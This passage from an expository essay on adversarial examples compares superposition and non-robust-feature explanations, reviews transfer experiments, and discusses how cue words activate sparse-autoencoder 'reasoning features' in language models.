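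In their SAEs, a strong attack also increased the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack hardly changed it (128). We would expect this increase if the strong attack works by adding up many small overlaps. That explanation would also fit Saiyed and colleagues' finding that allowing only a few active features weakens attacks, although they didn't test it.

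All of these vision experiments used pixel changes too small to see. They show that overlapping features are enough to make some attacks possible, but not that an igloo or a traffic light fools a classifier through interference. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition isn't necessary for adversarial examples.

### Patterns that people do not notice

A different account says that the classifier has learned something true about its data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input, whether or not the network gives it a direction of its own. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature $f$ is useful if

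$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho$$

for some positive $\rho$. It is *non-robust* if small changes to the input can destroy or reverse this correlation. A faint texture might help to distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, for instance, and a classifier trained only for accuracy has no reason to ignore it. An attacker can add the texture of a cat to a dog without anyone noticing.

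To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to training images so that a standard classifier assigned each one to a different class. They then labelled each image with that wrong class. A picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", and the only connection with cats was the invisible change. They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

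| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is especially surprising. If every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learned from the visible animals would call dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The actual classifier reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from the small changes, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the class.

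These patterns may be partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which labels a computer would give them. For most of the images, their guesses were correct at a rate well above chance. Those images may not have been typical of ones made with the tiny perturbations that Ilyas and colleagues used, but people can apparently recognise something in at least some attacks if they know what to look for.

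### Predictions about transfer

The two accounts give different reasons why an attack made for one network also fools another. According to Ilyas and colleagues, an attack transfers if both networks have learned the same brittle patterns. They trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned best from these images, as their account predicts.

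If interference is the cause, attacks should transfer only between networks that store the same features at similar angles to each other. Rotating an entire arrangement makes no difference, because it preserves those angles. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often the input features in their toy task occurred together. When the features were independent, differently initialised networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some features came in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the features in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

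For real photographs, both accounts predict that many attacks transfer between networks, so transfer alone can't be used to determine which account is right. Networks trained on similar images can learn the same brittle patterns, and the same correlations can lead them to similar overlaps. In the vision transformers, the pattern of overlaps between classes was similar across random starting points.

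*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses transfer to separate non-robust features from bugs in a single network. The researchers trained four more copies of each network from different starting points and measured whether an attack also changed the copies' outputs. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks had little effect on the copies when pixels could change by up to 3/255, and 0.2% when they could change by up to 8/255. Attacks built not to transfer were also fragile. Cropping, rotation and colour changes returned about 86% of them to the original class, compared with about 4.5% of standard attacks. But this measure would count overlaps that all the copies share as non-robust features.

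The accounts may also both be right. Gorton and Lewis suggest that Ilyas and colleagues' altered images taught new networks something useful because the attacks contained interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not repeat the experiment to check this. Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a feature is brittle depends partly on its direction in the network. The same property of the data could be robust in a network that stores it separately and brittle in one where it overlaps with others.

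### A false alarm or a broader trigger?

Given these accounts, a successful copy-paste attack doesn't show why the pasted object activates a unit and changes the prediction. The network may have learned to use the object as evidence, or the object's direction may happen to overlap with another feature's, and the attack looks the same in either case. Using a natural object rules out hidden motifs in a synthesised patch, but it doesn't rule out overlap.

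If we knew the features' directions and strengths, we could distinguish interference from a learned activation by subtraction. In the example above, only the second feature was present, and $h$ was $(3, 4)$. Subtracting that feature's contribution of $(3, 4)$ leaves nothing, so the first detector's activation was interference. If the network had also learned to activate the first feature at strength 3 whenever it sees the second, $h$ would be $(6, 4)$, and the same subtraction would leave $(3, 0)$, the first feature's contribution. In a real network, we would have to estimate the directions with an SAE or a similar method, whose errors could easily be as large as the effect.

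A defender of interpretations could reply that the distinction between true and false activations matters less than it seems. If a later layer reads the same direction with the same threshold, a false activation affects the output just as a true one would. The defender would then count everything that activates the detector as part of its trigger, and use the attack to improve a description that was too narrow.

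In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Earlier researchers had called such features "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues selected 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted a few words or phrases strongly associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. Many of them would be better described as responding to words like "wait" and "but" than to reasoning.

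The test measured each increase against the feature's usual variation between texts, so some activations may have been weaker than those on real reasoning even when the increase counted as large. For the features that passed this test, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the candidates met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

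Ma and colleagues think the sparsity penalty favours such cues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations for a piece of reasoning have a component of 3 along the direction for "wait" and components of 0.3 along each of 100 other directions, which depend on how the reasoning is phrased. If all these directions are perpendicular, the 100 small components together also have length 3. If the SAE has one feature for each direction and $\lambda$ is 1, the best code lowers the "wait" entry to 2.5 and sets all the others to zero. Real SAEs have many more features and could learn separate ones for common kinds of reasoning, so this example only shows how the problem can arise.

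Finding a feature that tracks a cue doesn't show that the model represents only the cue. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on single-token activations and others on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, all from the same layer of one model. They removed cue words from texts in which a model backtracks, abandoning one approach to try another. The token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5% of these cases, while the best passage-level SAE detected 66%. The 66% is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that activated on every text would find every case. If that rate is low, the model's activations contained information about backtracking that the token-level features missed.

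A larger dictionary may not help. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features of vision SAEs to human-labelled concepts, then checked the matches by changing specific attributes in the input. SAEs with more features sometimes tracked these changes less well.

The reply is less convincing for "mycelium" in the headline about Colgate. Nobody has proposed a description that covers both what the feature normally responds to and why this word silences it. Adding an exception after each failure, such as one for "mycelium", explains nothing unless the revised description also predicts something new, for example that "mycelium" silences the feature in other headlines about job cuts, or that names of other fungi do the same. The search looked for a new token for each text, so its results don't show whether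 either prediction is true.
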